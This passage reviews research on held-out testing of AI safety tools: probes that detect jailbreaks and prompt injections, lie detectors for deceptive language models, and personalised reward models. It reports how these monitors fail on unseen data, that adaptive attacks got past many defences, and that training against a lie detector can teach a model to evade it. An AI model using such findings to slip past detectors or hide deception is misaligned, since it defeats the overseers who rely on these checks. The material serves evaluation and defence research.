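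A private set can also gradually stop being held out. To test a model that runs on a developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the tasks there and trust the developer not to train on them. Even a developer that never reads a task can tune to the set by testing many versions of a model and releasing the one with the best score.

A lower score on private tasks doesn't prove contamination either. If an agent solves 70 per cent of a benchmark's public tasks and 55 per cent of its private ones, it may have memorised some public solutions, or the private tasks may be harder. To help distinguish the two, the evaluator could run an older model whose training ended before the public tasks existed. If the older model does equally well on both sets, contamination is the more likely explanation. If it shows a similar gap, the private tasks are probably harder.

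The evaluator could also try to compare the two sets using difficulties predicted with Ge and colleagues' method. But those predictions are based on past results from agents that may have memorised public tasks. A task that many agents had memorised would look easy, and the predictor could then underestimate the difficulty of similar private tasks.

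## What happens when whole datasets or kinds of deception are held out in safety testing?

Developers of safety classifiers often combine public datasets, each made by a different team. If they split the records at random, every source appears in both the training and the test data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much worse detectors of malicious prompts do when a whole source is missing from training.

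### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47 per cent of them malicious. The malicious prompts include open requests for harmful information, jailbreaks meant to make a language model break its safety rules, attempts to extract hidden information such as a password, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model has to process, such as an email. Fomin merged two datasets that used the same setup, which left 17 to hold out.

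Fomin recorded the activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B at the end of each user message and trained a probe on them to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. Five-fold cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996. Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out testing, training 17 probes and testing each on the one dataset left out of its training. Their pooled predictions had an AUC of 0.912. The AUC dropped by a similar or larger amount with three other language models.

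| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin puts the gaps at 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the two AUCs for the smallest model differ by nearly 17.

Some of the gap may come from pooling the scores of 17 different probes, which can artificially lower the AUC. The best alarm threshold varied from 0.01 for some held-out datasets to 0.73 for another. But a company that applies one threshold to all its traffic would have the same difficulty, so the lower AUC partly reflects a real problem.

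Detection also varied widely between datasets, which the average doesn't show. With a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probes caught 98.9 per cent of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, but only 42.8 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Results for one language model don't carry over to another, since the probe for the smallest Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. The 95 per cent interval around the pooled AUC is narrow, from 0.911 to 0.915, but it applies to new prompts from these 17 datasets, not to prompts from a new dataset.

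### How the source gives away the label

Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. A probe can label these prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from, just as a classifier can get a diagnosis right by recognising the person. For example, the Mosscap dataset consists of attempts to extract a password, and every prompt comes with the same system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model). A probe could learn to flag those instructions, and it would then also flag a harmless question that followed them.

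The activations used by the probes also contained information about which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a classifier on them to name the dataset, and it was right 89.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing among 18 datasets. On new Mosscap prompts, the probes' accuracy was 99.5 per cent when the training data included other Mosscap prompts and 79.4 per cent when the whole dataset was left out.

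Leaving out a dataset can also create a misleading pattern in the remaining training data. Accuracy on Enron, a collection of ordinary business emails, fell from 99.2 to 82.6 per cent when it was left out of training, and all the errors were false alarms. Two of the remaining datasets consist largely or partly of emails with hidden attacks, so without Enron a probe could learn that emails are usually malicious. Fomin didn't test this explanation, but if it's right, the lower score is too pessimistic for a developer whose training data will include ordinary emails.

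To check whether single-label datasets alone caused the gap, Fomin looked at datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts. Across five of these, accuracy was 12.5 points lower when whole datasets were held out than in cross-validation, with gaps from 3.4 to 22.2 points. This excludes BIPIA, a sixth mixed dataset that is 95 per cent attacks. Including it raises the average gap to 41.1 points. Given the dataset sizes, that figure is possible only if the probe got at most about 9 per cent of BIPIA right, compared with 63 per cent in the main test. Fomin therefore seems to have retrained the probes on mixed datasets alone, which would be a stronger check than dropping the single-label datasets from the average.

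A mixed dataset can still contain shortcuts, for example if its attacks and its harmless prompts come from different websites. Fomin also found that 10.5 per cent of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact duplicates in other datasets. Holding out one dataset left copies of some of its prompts in the training data, so removing duplicates would probably have widened the gap.

Fomin works at Zenity, a security company, and the paper reports that its probes outperform several released detectors on some kinds of attack. The finding about held-out datasets is less open to suspicion, because holding out datasets lowers those probes' scores. Fomin has published the code, and the datasets are public.

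### Which features depend on one dataset?

Fomin also looked for the parts of a probe that depend on a single dataset. The activations themselves are hard to interpret, because each number in them contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites them as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt, and each feature ideally stands for one recognizable concept. Fomin trained a probe on these features and then calculated the retention of each one:

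retention = lowest value, over all held-out datasets, of (weight without that dataset / weight with all datasets)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the probe trained on all the datasets, 1.9 without dataset A, 2.1 without dataset B and 0.2 without dataset C. The ratios to the full weight are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.1. Retention is the lowest ratio, 0.1, so nearly all of the feature's weight depends on dataset C. A negative retention means the feature counts as evidence of an attack when the probe is trained on all the datasets, but as evidence against one when some dataset is left out, or the reverse.

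Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that rule, 28 per cent of the features with the largest weights in the Llama probe were shortcuts (14 of 50), as were 44 per cent in the Gemma probe. The Llama share would fall to 14 per cent with a cutoff of 0.3 and rise to 56 per cent with 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were much more active on attacks than on harmless prompts, so a developer who compared only average activity would have trusted them. One kept only 3 per cent of its weight when a single dataset was left out.

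A feature can have low retention and still be useful. If only one dataset contains attacks hidden in tool output, a feature that correctly detects them will lose its weight when that dataset is missing. The shortcuts alone also don't explain the gap. When Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts from the probe, the average AUC on mixed datasets changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Retention is therefore more useful for deciding which features to inspect than for repairing the probe.

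### Holding out a whole kind of attack

A new dataset often contains a familiar kind of attack. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, so when one is held out, the probe still learns from the other. Fomin also tried leave-one-category-out testing, which removes all the datasets in a category at once. The table gives the accuracy of the Llama probes.

| Category | One dataset held out | Whole category held out |
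|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Only harmful requests became much harder to detect. The small drop for jailbreaks doesn't show that probes can detect kinds of attack they weren't trained on, because at least two of the mixed datasets, which weren't part of the category Fomin removed, also contain jailbreaks. To hold out jailbreaks completely, a developer would have to label the individual prompts in the mixed datasets and remove the jailbreaks.

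Holding out related datasets as well sometimes improved accuracy. Accuracy on LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails, was 9.9 points higher when the other datasets of indirect injections were held out too. Results varied more between datasets in the same category than between categories. The probes caught 90.8 per cent of the requests in AdvBench when it was held out, more than twice the share for HarmBench, so testing on only one of the two would give a developer a very misleading idea of how well a probe detects harmful requests.

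### Remedies that didn't work

Fomin tried seven ways to raise the score on held-out datasets, but none came close to eliminating the gap. In one, a second classifier was trained to identify the source dataset, and the detector was trained to learn features that prevent this. This raised the overall score by 0.4 points, but the effect on individual datasets varied greatly between runs. Three versions of weighting training prompts according to dataset size or kind of attack lowered the score by 0.5 to 1.0 points. Balancing attacks and harmless prompts made almost no difference. Removing the shortcut features from the Gemma probe gave the largest gain, 0.7 points.

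The other remedy was to remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the source dataset. This lowered the score by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had practically no effect. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. It seems that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps identify attacks, so a developer can't remove one without damaging the other. Fomin acknowledges that the experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

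### Other tests of attack detectors

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, compared a random split of nine jailbreak datasets with a split by source, training on four sources and testing on the other five. On the random split, the classifiers that needed the least compute, which rely on how often words and character sequences appear, did about as well as a fine-tuned language model. On the held-out sources, these classifiers all had an F1 score below 0.43. F1 combines the share of attacks a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

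Attacks made up 97 per cent of the held-out test, so nearly any alarm would be correct, and an F1 of 0.43 means catching only about 27 per cent of the attacks. A classifier that flagged everything would have scored about 0.98, so the test is a poor way to compare classifiers. The five held-out sources also differed from the training sources in attack strategy, so the drop reflects both a new dataset and a new kind of attack. The paper argues for using cheap classifiers in most cases, and two of its authors are affiliated with the company Trustwise.

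The same study found that 72 per cent of the held-out attacks were scored as harmless with high confidence. A common way to save money is to have a cheap classifier handle the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to a more expensive model. This fails for these attacks because the cheap classifier never sends them on.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) found the same problem in three released prompt injection detectors. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag about 1 per cent of the harmless prompts in one dataset, then kept it fixed on other data. The share of missed attacks ranged from 1 to 97 per cent, but the detectors gave the attacks they missed an average probability of at most 1 per cent of being attacks. A low threshold could partly explain these low probabilities, because an attack counts as missed only if it scores below the threshold.

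Biswas also shows that calibration error, a standard check, would not reveal these misses. It measures how far a detector's stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies. One detector had a low error of 0.06 on a test of 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, but an error of 0.91 on the attacks alone. Attacks made up about 7 per cent of the test, so a detector that gave every document a probability of zero would have had an error of only 0.07.

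These two studies support Fomin's conclusion but aren't fully independent of it, because they share several datasets with Fomin's collection, including AdvBench, HarmBench and BIPIA. Biswas also didn't train the detectors, so although the data wasn't used to set the threshold, it may have been used to train the detectors.

### Lie detectors tested on other kinds of lie

Researchers also train probes to detect when a language model is lying. They usually have few real examples of deception, so they train on simple ones, such as false statements of fact, and hope the probe will work on other kinds of deception.

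In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on conversations from DolusChat, a dataset with three kinds of lie (fabrications, omissions and exaggerations). They tested the probes on four other kinds of lie from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers generated by language models. The table gives the AUC for probes trained on fabrications, using two layers of Mistral Small 3.1. The last column is for a probe trained on half of the test dataset and tested on the other half.

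| Lie in the test | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the same dataset (later layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a false claim about itself, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUC of 0.13 means that the probe gave honest answers a higher lie score than lies in 87 per cent of comparisons, far from the 50 per cent expected by chance. Reversing the probe's scores would raise the AUC to 0.87 on this dataset but ruin its results on the false claims in the top row. A developer who encountered a new kind of lie wouldn't know whether to reverse them.

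Training on other kinds of lie didn't solve this problem. Omissions, exaggerations and fabrications each worked best for some combination of test and layer, but a mixture of all three never did. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, so the exact order may be due to chance. The last column also isn't strictly comparable with the others, because its probes used activations recorded after the researchers had asked the model whether it had just been deceptive.

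In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 200 statements of fact. Each statement appeared once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe had to tell which instruction the model had received. Across ten deception datasets, including lies under social pressure and deliberate underperformance on tests, probes trained with the usual instruction had an average AUC of 0.689, ranging from 0.374 to 0.984. They then tried dozens of other instructions, some aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or bluffing.

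| Probe | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Usual instruction | 0.689 |
| Best single instruction for all ten datasets | 0.721 |
| Best targeted instruction for each dataset | 0.797 |

When they instead trained a probe on part of each test dataset, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

The 0.797 is too optimistic, because the researchers picked the best instruction for each dataset after seeing the results. Luck explains only part of this, since the best of the 16 instructions on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent by chance. On 12 of 16 artificial datasets, each covering one kind of deception, the probe aimed at that kind beat the usual one. The 0.721 isn't from a full holdout of datasets either, because the researchers chose that instruction using samples from three of the ten.

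*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests what an outside auditor needs to detect lies in four large language models. The auditor first gets only the reply, then also the word probabilities, and then a growing number of the model's layers. For kinds of lie seen in training, access to one hidden layer improved detection most, and further layers added little. For unseen kinds, more access didn't always help, but a larger probe did. The benefit of more access may be limited because extra layers also contain more features specific to the training lies. Moustafa and colleagues found that more complex probes helped only in some cases, so it would be premature to rely on larger probes to detect new kinds of lie.

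### What are the probes tracking?

A probe may fail on a held-out kind of lie because it learned something that was only correlated with lying in its training data. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this with language models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The models gave false answers in character and true answers as ordinary assistants, and earlier probes mostly distinguished the two well.

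However, the true and false answers followed different system prompts, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore put both answers after the character's prompt. In a third test, they asked a question with a formatting instruction, and offered a correct answer that broke the instruction and a wrong answer that followed it. The table gives the AUC for ranking true answers above false ones with Llama 3.3 70B.

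| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Correct answer breaks instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies from DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
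| New probe: facts, plus false answers given on instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes seem to track obedience as well as truth, which would explain why they gave obedient wrong answers higher truth scores than disobedient correct ones. The new probe avoids this because its training data includes false answers that obey an instruction. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore expected, and the same-prompt result is better evidence that it works.

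Von Klinski and colleagues warn that other misleading cues probably remain. With the model Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on three tests for known cues, including the one about obedience, but its AUC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

The DolusChat probe did well on both character tests, but Moustafa and colleagues' DolusChat probes failed badly when models denied having hazardous knowledge. Although the two teams used different language models and very different amounts of training data, the contrast suggests that good results on one held-out kind of lie are weak evidence that a probe will detect another.

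### A poor detector or a different concept?

A low score on a held-out dataset can also mean that the training and test data use the same label for different things. One of the released detectors in Fomin's comparison, from ProtectAI, caught none of the harmful requests. It is designed to detect prompt injections, and a plain request for dangerous information isn't an injection. The result doesn't show that it detects injections poorly, but it would be a poor choice for a company that needs to block harmful requests.

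Researchers disagree about what should be labeled a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a flat-earther. They argue that the user sees the same false content either way. Natarajan and colleagues count it as an error when a probe flags harmless fiction or role-play. The same probe could therefore score high under one team's definition and low under the other's, and a better probe wouldn't settle which definition a company should use.

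Training a new probe on the held-out dataset can show whether the activations contain enough information to separate lies from honest answers there. In nearly all of the tests above, the new probe did well, so they do. But it may be using shortcuts within that dataset, so its success doesn't show that it has found deception or settle which of the two explanations is right.

The dataset in which models deny hazardous knowledge shows how strong such a shortcut can be. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Lies* that 125 of the 139 lies by Llama 3.3 70B in this dataset are denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without looking at any activations, gives an AUC of 0.916. A probe that reacts to denials could therefore get an AUC near 0.9 if it scores them as deceptive, or near 0.1 if it scores them as honest. Such a reaction to wording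 could also explain the very low AUCs that Moustafa and colleagues interpret as a sign that models represent this kind of lie in the opposite way to a fabrication.

To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that used the same sentence to deny knowing the answer. For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. On Llama and Qwen, the detectors they had built by contrasting deceptive and honest role-play did no better on these replies than random directions in the models' activations. Another detector was built by contrasting questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same denial. It separated the lies from the honest replies clearly on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

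This suggests that, on at least some models, the activations contain information about whether the model knows the answer, and that the role-play detectors mostly missed it. Here the low scores do point to poor detectors, because the definition of a lie stayed the same and only the misleading cue was removed. But the lies and honest denials still answered different questions, so differences in topic could have helped the detector that worked.

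A good ranking may also be of little practical use if honest answers far outnumber lies. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1 per cent of the honest answers in each dataset. None of the six detectors they tested this way caught even half of the lies on any of the four models.

### Attackers who adapt

A held-out dataset is a fixed sample. The people who made it wrote or collected the prompts without seeing how the detector would respond, whereas an attacker can try an attack, see whether it works, and change it. Some of Fomin's datasets come from contests in which people did adapt their attacks, but to the defences in those contests rather than to Fomin's probes.

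Repeated attempts alone greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. If a filter catches 95 per cent of the attacks in a held-out dataset, and an attacker makes 20 independent attempts that are no better than those in the dataset, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better, and could then reuse whatever worked. Future attacks are therefore not exchangeable with the held-out ones, and adding more datasets of the same kind doesn't fix this.

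Fomin accepts this limit and cites a study in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. A language model could also adapt to a lie detector if developers used the detector's outputs to train the model. Cundy and Gleave, who created DolusChat, found that such training can make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector.

A poor score on held-out datasets is still a useful warning. If a probe misses more than half of HarmBench, it fails on requests that weren't written to evade it, so an attacker may not need to adapt. A good score doesn't show that the probe will withstand attackers who do adapt. Fomin therefore recommends combining held-out datasets with adversarial testing and continued red-teaming.

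## What happens when whole users or raters are held out?

Safety classifiers are usually trained on labels meant to hold for everybody. A reward model predicts what people prefer, and people differ, so its developer may also need to hold out people. OpenAI did this when it trained InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions.

### InstructGPT's customers and labellers

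*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts and about 40 paid labellers ranked the responses.

The researchers held out whole customers by splitting the data by user ID, so nobody in the training set appears in the validation or test sets. They kept at most 200 prompts from each user ID. An appendix instead describes a split by organisation ID, which would be stricter if colleagues send similar prompts, because a split by user could put one colleague in the training set and another in the test set. The test set has 3,196 prompts, fewer than two per customer on average, so clustering reduces precision only slightly.

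The main evaluation of InstructGPT relied on labellers who had also produced training data, so Ouyang and colleagues ran two tests with held-out labellers. In one, a separate group hired from the same vendors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers did.

In the other, they divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The reward models predicted 69.6 per cent of the held-out labellers' preferences, compared with 72.4 per cent for labellers in the training data. If the higher figure includes comparisons used in training, that explains part of the gap, and the change of labellers explains even less. We would expect a small gap, because these reward models receive only the prompt and the response, so they can't learn each labeller's tastes.

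Training labellers agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, and their disagreement limits how accurate a reward model of this kind can be. If labellers choose independently, a model that always predicted the more popular response would be right between 73 and 84 per cent of the time. It would be right 73 per cent of the time if labellers were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, and 84 per cent if all comparisons were equally contentious. We don't know how the disagreements are spread, so we can't tell whether 69.6 per cent is close to the best possible score.

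### Three targets and four data sets

The developer of a personalised reward model may want to know how accurate it is in three situations:

- **Seen users:** it predicts new comparisons by people in the training data.
- **Unseen users with no data:** it predicts the choices of people who haven't yet compared anything.
- **Unseen users after a few comparisons:** it predicts the later choices of new people who have supplied some examples.

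A model's score on one group of users can be a poor guide to its score on another. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* reports that VPL, an earlier personalised method, had been tested only on users seen in training. When a model has no data on a user, disagreement between people caps its accuracy. If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other, a model that can't tell those people apart can be right at most 51 per cent of the time.

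*LoRe* covers both seen users and unseen users who have given a few examples. Its method gives each user their own weights on a shared set of reward functions. Suppose one function rewards detail and another rewards brevity. A long answer scores 2 for detail and 0 for brevity, and a short answer scores 0 and 1. With equal weights, their weighted totals are 1 and 0.5. The formula that the Rasch model applies to ability minus difficulty converts this difference of 0.5 into a 62 per cent probability that the user prefers the long answer. If a new user keeps choosing short answers and the weights move to 0.2 and 0.8, the totals become 0.4 and 0.8, and the probability falls to 40 per cent. The method adapts to this user by keeping the shared functions fixed and finding the weights that make the user's few stated preferences most probable. It learns the shared functions from data, so they may not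 have such clear meanings.

The experiment needs four data sets:

| Data set | Whose comparisons it contains | What the developer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Seen users | Fits the shared functions and these users' weights |
| Test for seen users | Seen users | Measures accuracy on their other comparisons |
| Few examples | Unseen users | Fits only these users' weights |
| Test for unseen users | Unseen users | Measures accuracy after adaptation |

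A developer can measure accuracy for users with no data by skipping the few examples and using default weights. *LoRe* doesn't report that score for its own method, but it does report the accuracy of a single reward model shared by all users. The shared model doesn't use those examples, so its accuracy on unseen users serves as a score for users with no data.

### What the tests contained

*LoRe* uses three preference datasets. The users in PersonalLLM are simulated. In Reddit TLDR, paid workers compared two summaries of a Reddit post. In PRISM, people from 75 countries judged responses in their own live conversations with language models.

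| Collection | Seen and unseen users | Training comparisons per seen user | Examples per unseen user |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 1,000 and 1,000, simulated | 45 | 9 |
| Reddit TLDR | 20 and 20, real | 100 or 150 | 50 |
| PRISM | 643 and 643, real | about 4 | about 4 |

The Reddit collection has only 40 workers after the researchers remove those with fewer than 50 annotations, but each worker has about 4,000 labelled pairs, half of them used for testing.

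Only PersonalLLM clearly holds out prompts as well as users. Its 1,000 test prompts are separate from the 9,402 training prompts, so both the users and the prompts are new to the shared functions. For the Reddit data, *LoRe* splits each worker's pairs in half, so a pair that another worker also rated could appear in both training and testing. PRISM participants held their own conversations, so they probably share fewer prompts, but dividing one person's interactions at random could put parts of the same conversation on both sides of the split.

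*LoRe* draws an unseen Reddit worker's 50 examples at random from that worker's training half, but a product would have only a new user's earliest comparisons. If people's standards change as they gain experience, the random draw would make adaptation look easier than it is.

### How much did personalisation help?

In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the two experiments on real users and added their own method, Meta Reward Modeling. It also combines shared reward functions, but learns starting weights that adapt well from little data. Training imitates the arrival of a new user. It adapts the starting weights to a seen user with a tenth of that user's comparisons and measures the error on the rest. It then changes the starting weights and the shared functions to reduce that error.

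The table gives accuracy in per cent, with seen users before the slash and unseen users after it. The Reddit results use 100 training comparisons per seen user.

| Collection and study | One model for everybody | LoRe's method | Meta Reward Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users (*LoRe*) | 86.3 / 86.4 | 94.3 / 93.3 | – |
| Reddit TLDR (*LoRe*) | 60.0 / 60.0 | 65.0 / 66.2 | – |
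| Reddit TLDR (Cai and colleagues) | 67.8 / 67.8 | 68.1 / 68.6 | 68.7 / 69.0 |
| PRISM (*LoRe*) | 64.0 / 61.0 | 71.0 / 71.0 | – |
| PRISM (Cai and colleagues) | 64.3 / 64.2 | 63.0 / 63.1 | 64.8 / 64.9 |

The studies disagree about whether personalisation helps real people. On unseen PRISM users, *LoRe* reports a gain of 10 points over the shared model. When Cai and colleagues ran the same method, it was about 1 point worse than the shared model. On the Reddit data, the gain fell from 6.2 points to 0.8.

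Training can't explain all of the disagreement. Both studies also tested the released reward model Skywork-Reward without fitting it to these users. Its accuracy on unseen Reddit workers was 57.3 per cent in *LoRe* and 62.6 per cent in the later study. Splitting the workers differently at random changed these averages by only about a point, so the teams probably prepared the data or ran the model differently. Each team was also promoting its own method, so an independent replication would be valuable.

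Meta Reward Modeling beat the shared model by 0.7 points on unseen PRISM users and 1.2 on unseen Reddit workers. Cai and colleagues also report slightly higher scores of 65.2 and 69.6 when they started from a newer version of Skywork-Reward. The figures in the table are for methods built on the older version.

Models score similarly on seen and unseen users in most of these tests, but this doesn't mean that people have similar preferences. In PRISM, users in both groups supplied about four comparisons each, so the model had about as much information about an unseen user's taste as about a seen user's. The shared model has no information about individual taste in either group, so its scores have little reason to differ.

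Larger gaps sometimes appear. In *LoRe*'s PRISM tests, a competing method called PAL scored 70.8 per cent on seen users but 59.0 on unseen ones, 2 points worse than the shared model. A developer who tested only on seen users would have chosen PAL over the shared model and served new users worse. But Cai and colleagues found almost no gap for PAL, at 61.7 and 61.4 per cent, so this example needs replication too.

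The standard deviations in both studies come from 20 random divisions of the same people. Leaving aside any variation from training, averages over 20 workers chosen from a fixed pool of 40 vary about 30 per cent less than averages over 20 workers drawn from a large population. The reported standard deviations therefore understate the uncertainty about results for other Reddit workers.

Developers may also want to know whether a method fails for particular people. For the worst tenth of unseen PRISM users, Meta Reward Modeling averaged 37.9 per cent accuracy, which is below chance. Part of this is luck, because any method will look bad if we pick out its lowest scores after the test. If the model's true accuracy were 65 per cent for every user, and each user made ten test comparisons, the worst tenth would still average about 37 per cent. To find out whether some people are harder to predict,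 the developer could pick the users with the lowest accuracy in one set of comparisons and test the model on another set from the same users.

### Why simulated users are easier

The simulated users in PersonalLLM are weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models. For every prompt, the mixture scores eight responses, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones become the pair to compare. Such pairs are much easier to rank than two responses of similar quality. The simulated choices also include no changes of preference or accidental clicks.

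The simulation also favours the method in *LoRe*, because the simulated users were built with the structure that the method assumes: each person's preferences are a weighted mixture of shared reward functions. The results show that the method can recover such mixtures from nine examples, but they don't show that human preferences have this form.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* has a similar limitation. Its researchers defined 13 properties of a response, such as its length and number of adverbs, and simulated users who each liked or disliked every property. They trained a personalised model on some of these users and tested it on 500 others, using separate prompts. After ten examples from a new user, it correctly predicted about 70 per cent of that user's preferences. Two older language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, performed at chance when given ten examples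 in the prompt. The personalised model had to learn the relevant properties, but it was built on the correct assumption that preferences were weighted sums of them.

The same paper also used reward models in place of users, eight on one dataset and ten on another. The researchers held out each model in turn and adapted to it using 50 examples. Their method matched or clearly beat the non-personalised one in most cases. The reward models had learned from human preferences, but each reflects an average over many people, so it may be quite unlike any one person. The researchers also kept only comparisons on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority. These give personalisation more room to help than ordinary traffic would.

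*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has 2,830 questions, each from a different real person, with criteria for what that person wants from an answer. For each question, the language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that follows the criteria and another that avoids them. The people who asked the questions didn't choose between the responses.

The best score on any of the three topics was 75.9 per cent, from Gemini-3-Flash, which received no information about the user in this test. The models fine-tuned for personalisation scored between 49 and 68 per cent. Gemini may have had an advantage because it was judging its own writing. Human annotators also rated the responses that avoid the criteria 0.3 to 0.7 points lower for general quality on a five-point scale, so a judge can beat chance by picking the better response without knowing the user. The benchmark has only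 one question per user, so it can't measure how well a model adapts to a person based on their earlier choices.

### More raters or more comparisons?

If a developer can afford 2,000 comparisons, they could ask 20 people for 100 each or 200 people for ten each. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* derives a bound that shows what each choice gives up. Suppose a reward model has a loss between 0 and 1 on each comparison. Let B be the variance of average loss between raters, and E the average variance within a rater. With G raters who each make m comparisons, the difference between the measured loss and the loss over all users is, with a chosen probability, at most:

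largest gap = [g + √(g² + 18gG(B + E/m))] / 3G

For 95 per cent probability, g is about 3.69. If B is 0.01 and E is 0.04, the bound gives:

| Raters | Comparisons from each | Total comparisons | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.149 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 0.148 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.030 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.014 |

As in the earlier test on 20 users, collecting 100 times as many comparisons from the same 20 people barely changes the bound, because it reduces only E/m. Spreading the original 2,000 comparisons over 200 people reduces the bound by four fifths.

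The bound applies to a model chosen before anyone sees the data. The paper's second bound covers a model that a developer selects using the data. It includes a penalty for the variety of models available, but still depends on the number of raters in a similar way. Actual gaps may be much smaller than either bound. Neither bound predicts accuracy, but in the simulations, accuracy on the 500 held-out users improved as the number of training raters grew.

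By this formula, one comparison from each of 2,000 people is the best use of the budget. That may suit a test of a finished model that doesn't adapt to its users. A model that adapts after 30 examples needs those 30 from each test user, plus at least one more to predict. It also needs several comparisons from each training rater, because a single choice reveals little about a person's taste. The developer must therefore balance the number of people against how much the model can learn about each one.

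### Do paid raters represent later users?

The bound assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people who will use the product, which InstructGPT's labellers were not. OpenAI hired them through two vendors and selected them partly for agreement with its researchers. They were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia. They also followed detailed instructions and judged responses to prompts written by other people, whose intentions they sometimes had to guess.

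Holding out raters answers part of this objection, because a reward model that had learned the quirks of a few labellers should be less accurate at predicting the preferences of others. Testing on the separately hired labellers answers a little more of it, because they hadn't taken OpenAI's screening test. But they agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time, slightly more than the training labellers did, so there is no sign that dropping the test brought in people with more varied preferences.

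But held-out raters can't expose a bias that all the raters share. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedged answers to simple questions, and suspected this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what is known. New labellers with the same instructions would tend to reward the same hedging, so the model could score well with them and still annoy its users. OpenAI accepts that more work is needed on broader groups of users and on requests where people disagree.

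Testing on held-out customers is also inconclusive. Their prompts test whether the model can handle requests from new customers, but paid labellers still decide which response is better. For most of the project, OpenAI also admitted customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which skewed the group towards the company's networks.

PRISM comes closer to a test on real users, because its participants judged answers to their own prompts. But *LoRe* and Cai and colleagues both split the participants at random, so many held-out people probably come from the same countries as people in the training data. A company planning to launch in a new country should hold out whole countries. Both studies also exclude people with fewer than six conversations, which removes more than 200 of the 1,500 participants, so their tests leave out people who try a product twice and leave. To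 include such people, the company could invite a random sample of its new users to compare responses in their first conversation, although those who accept may differ from those who decline.
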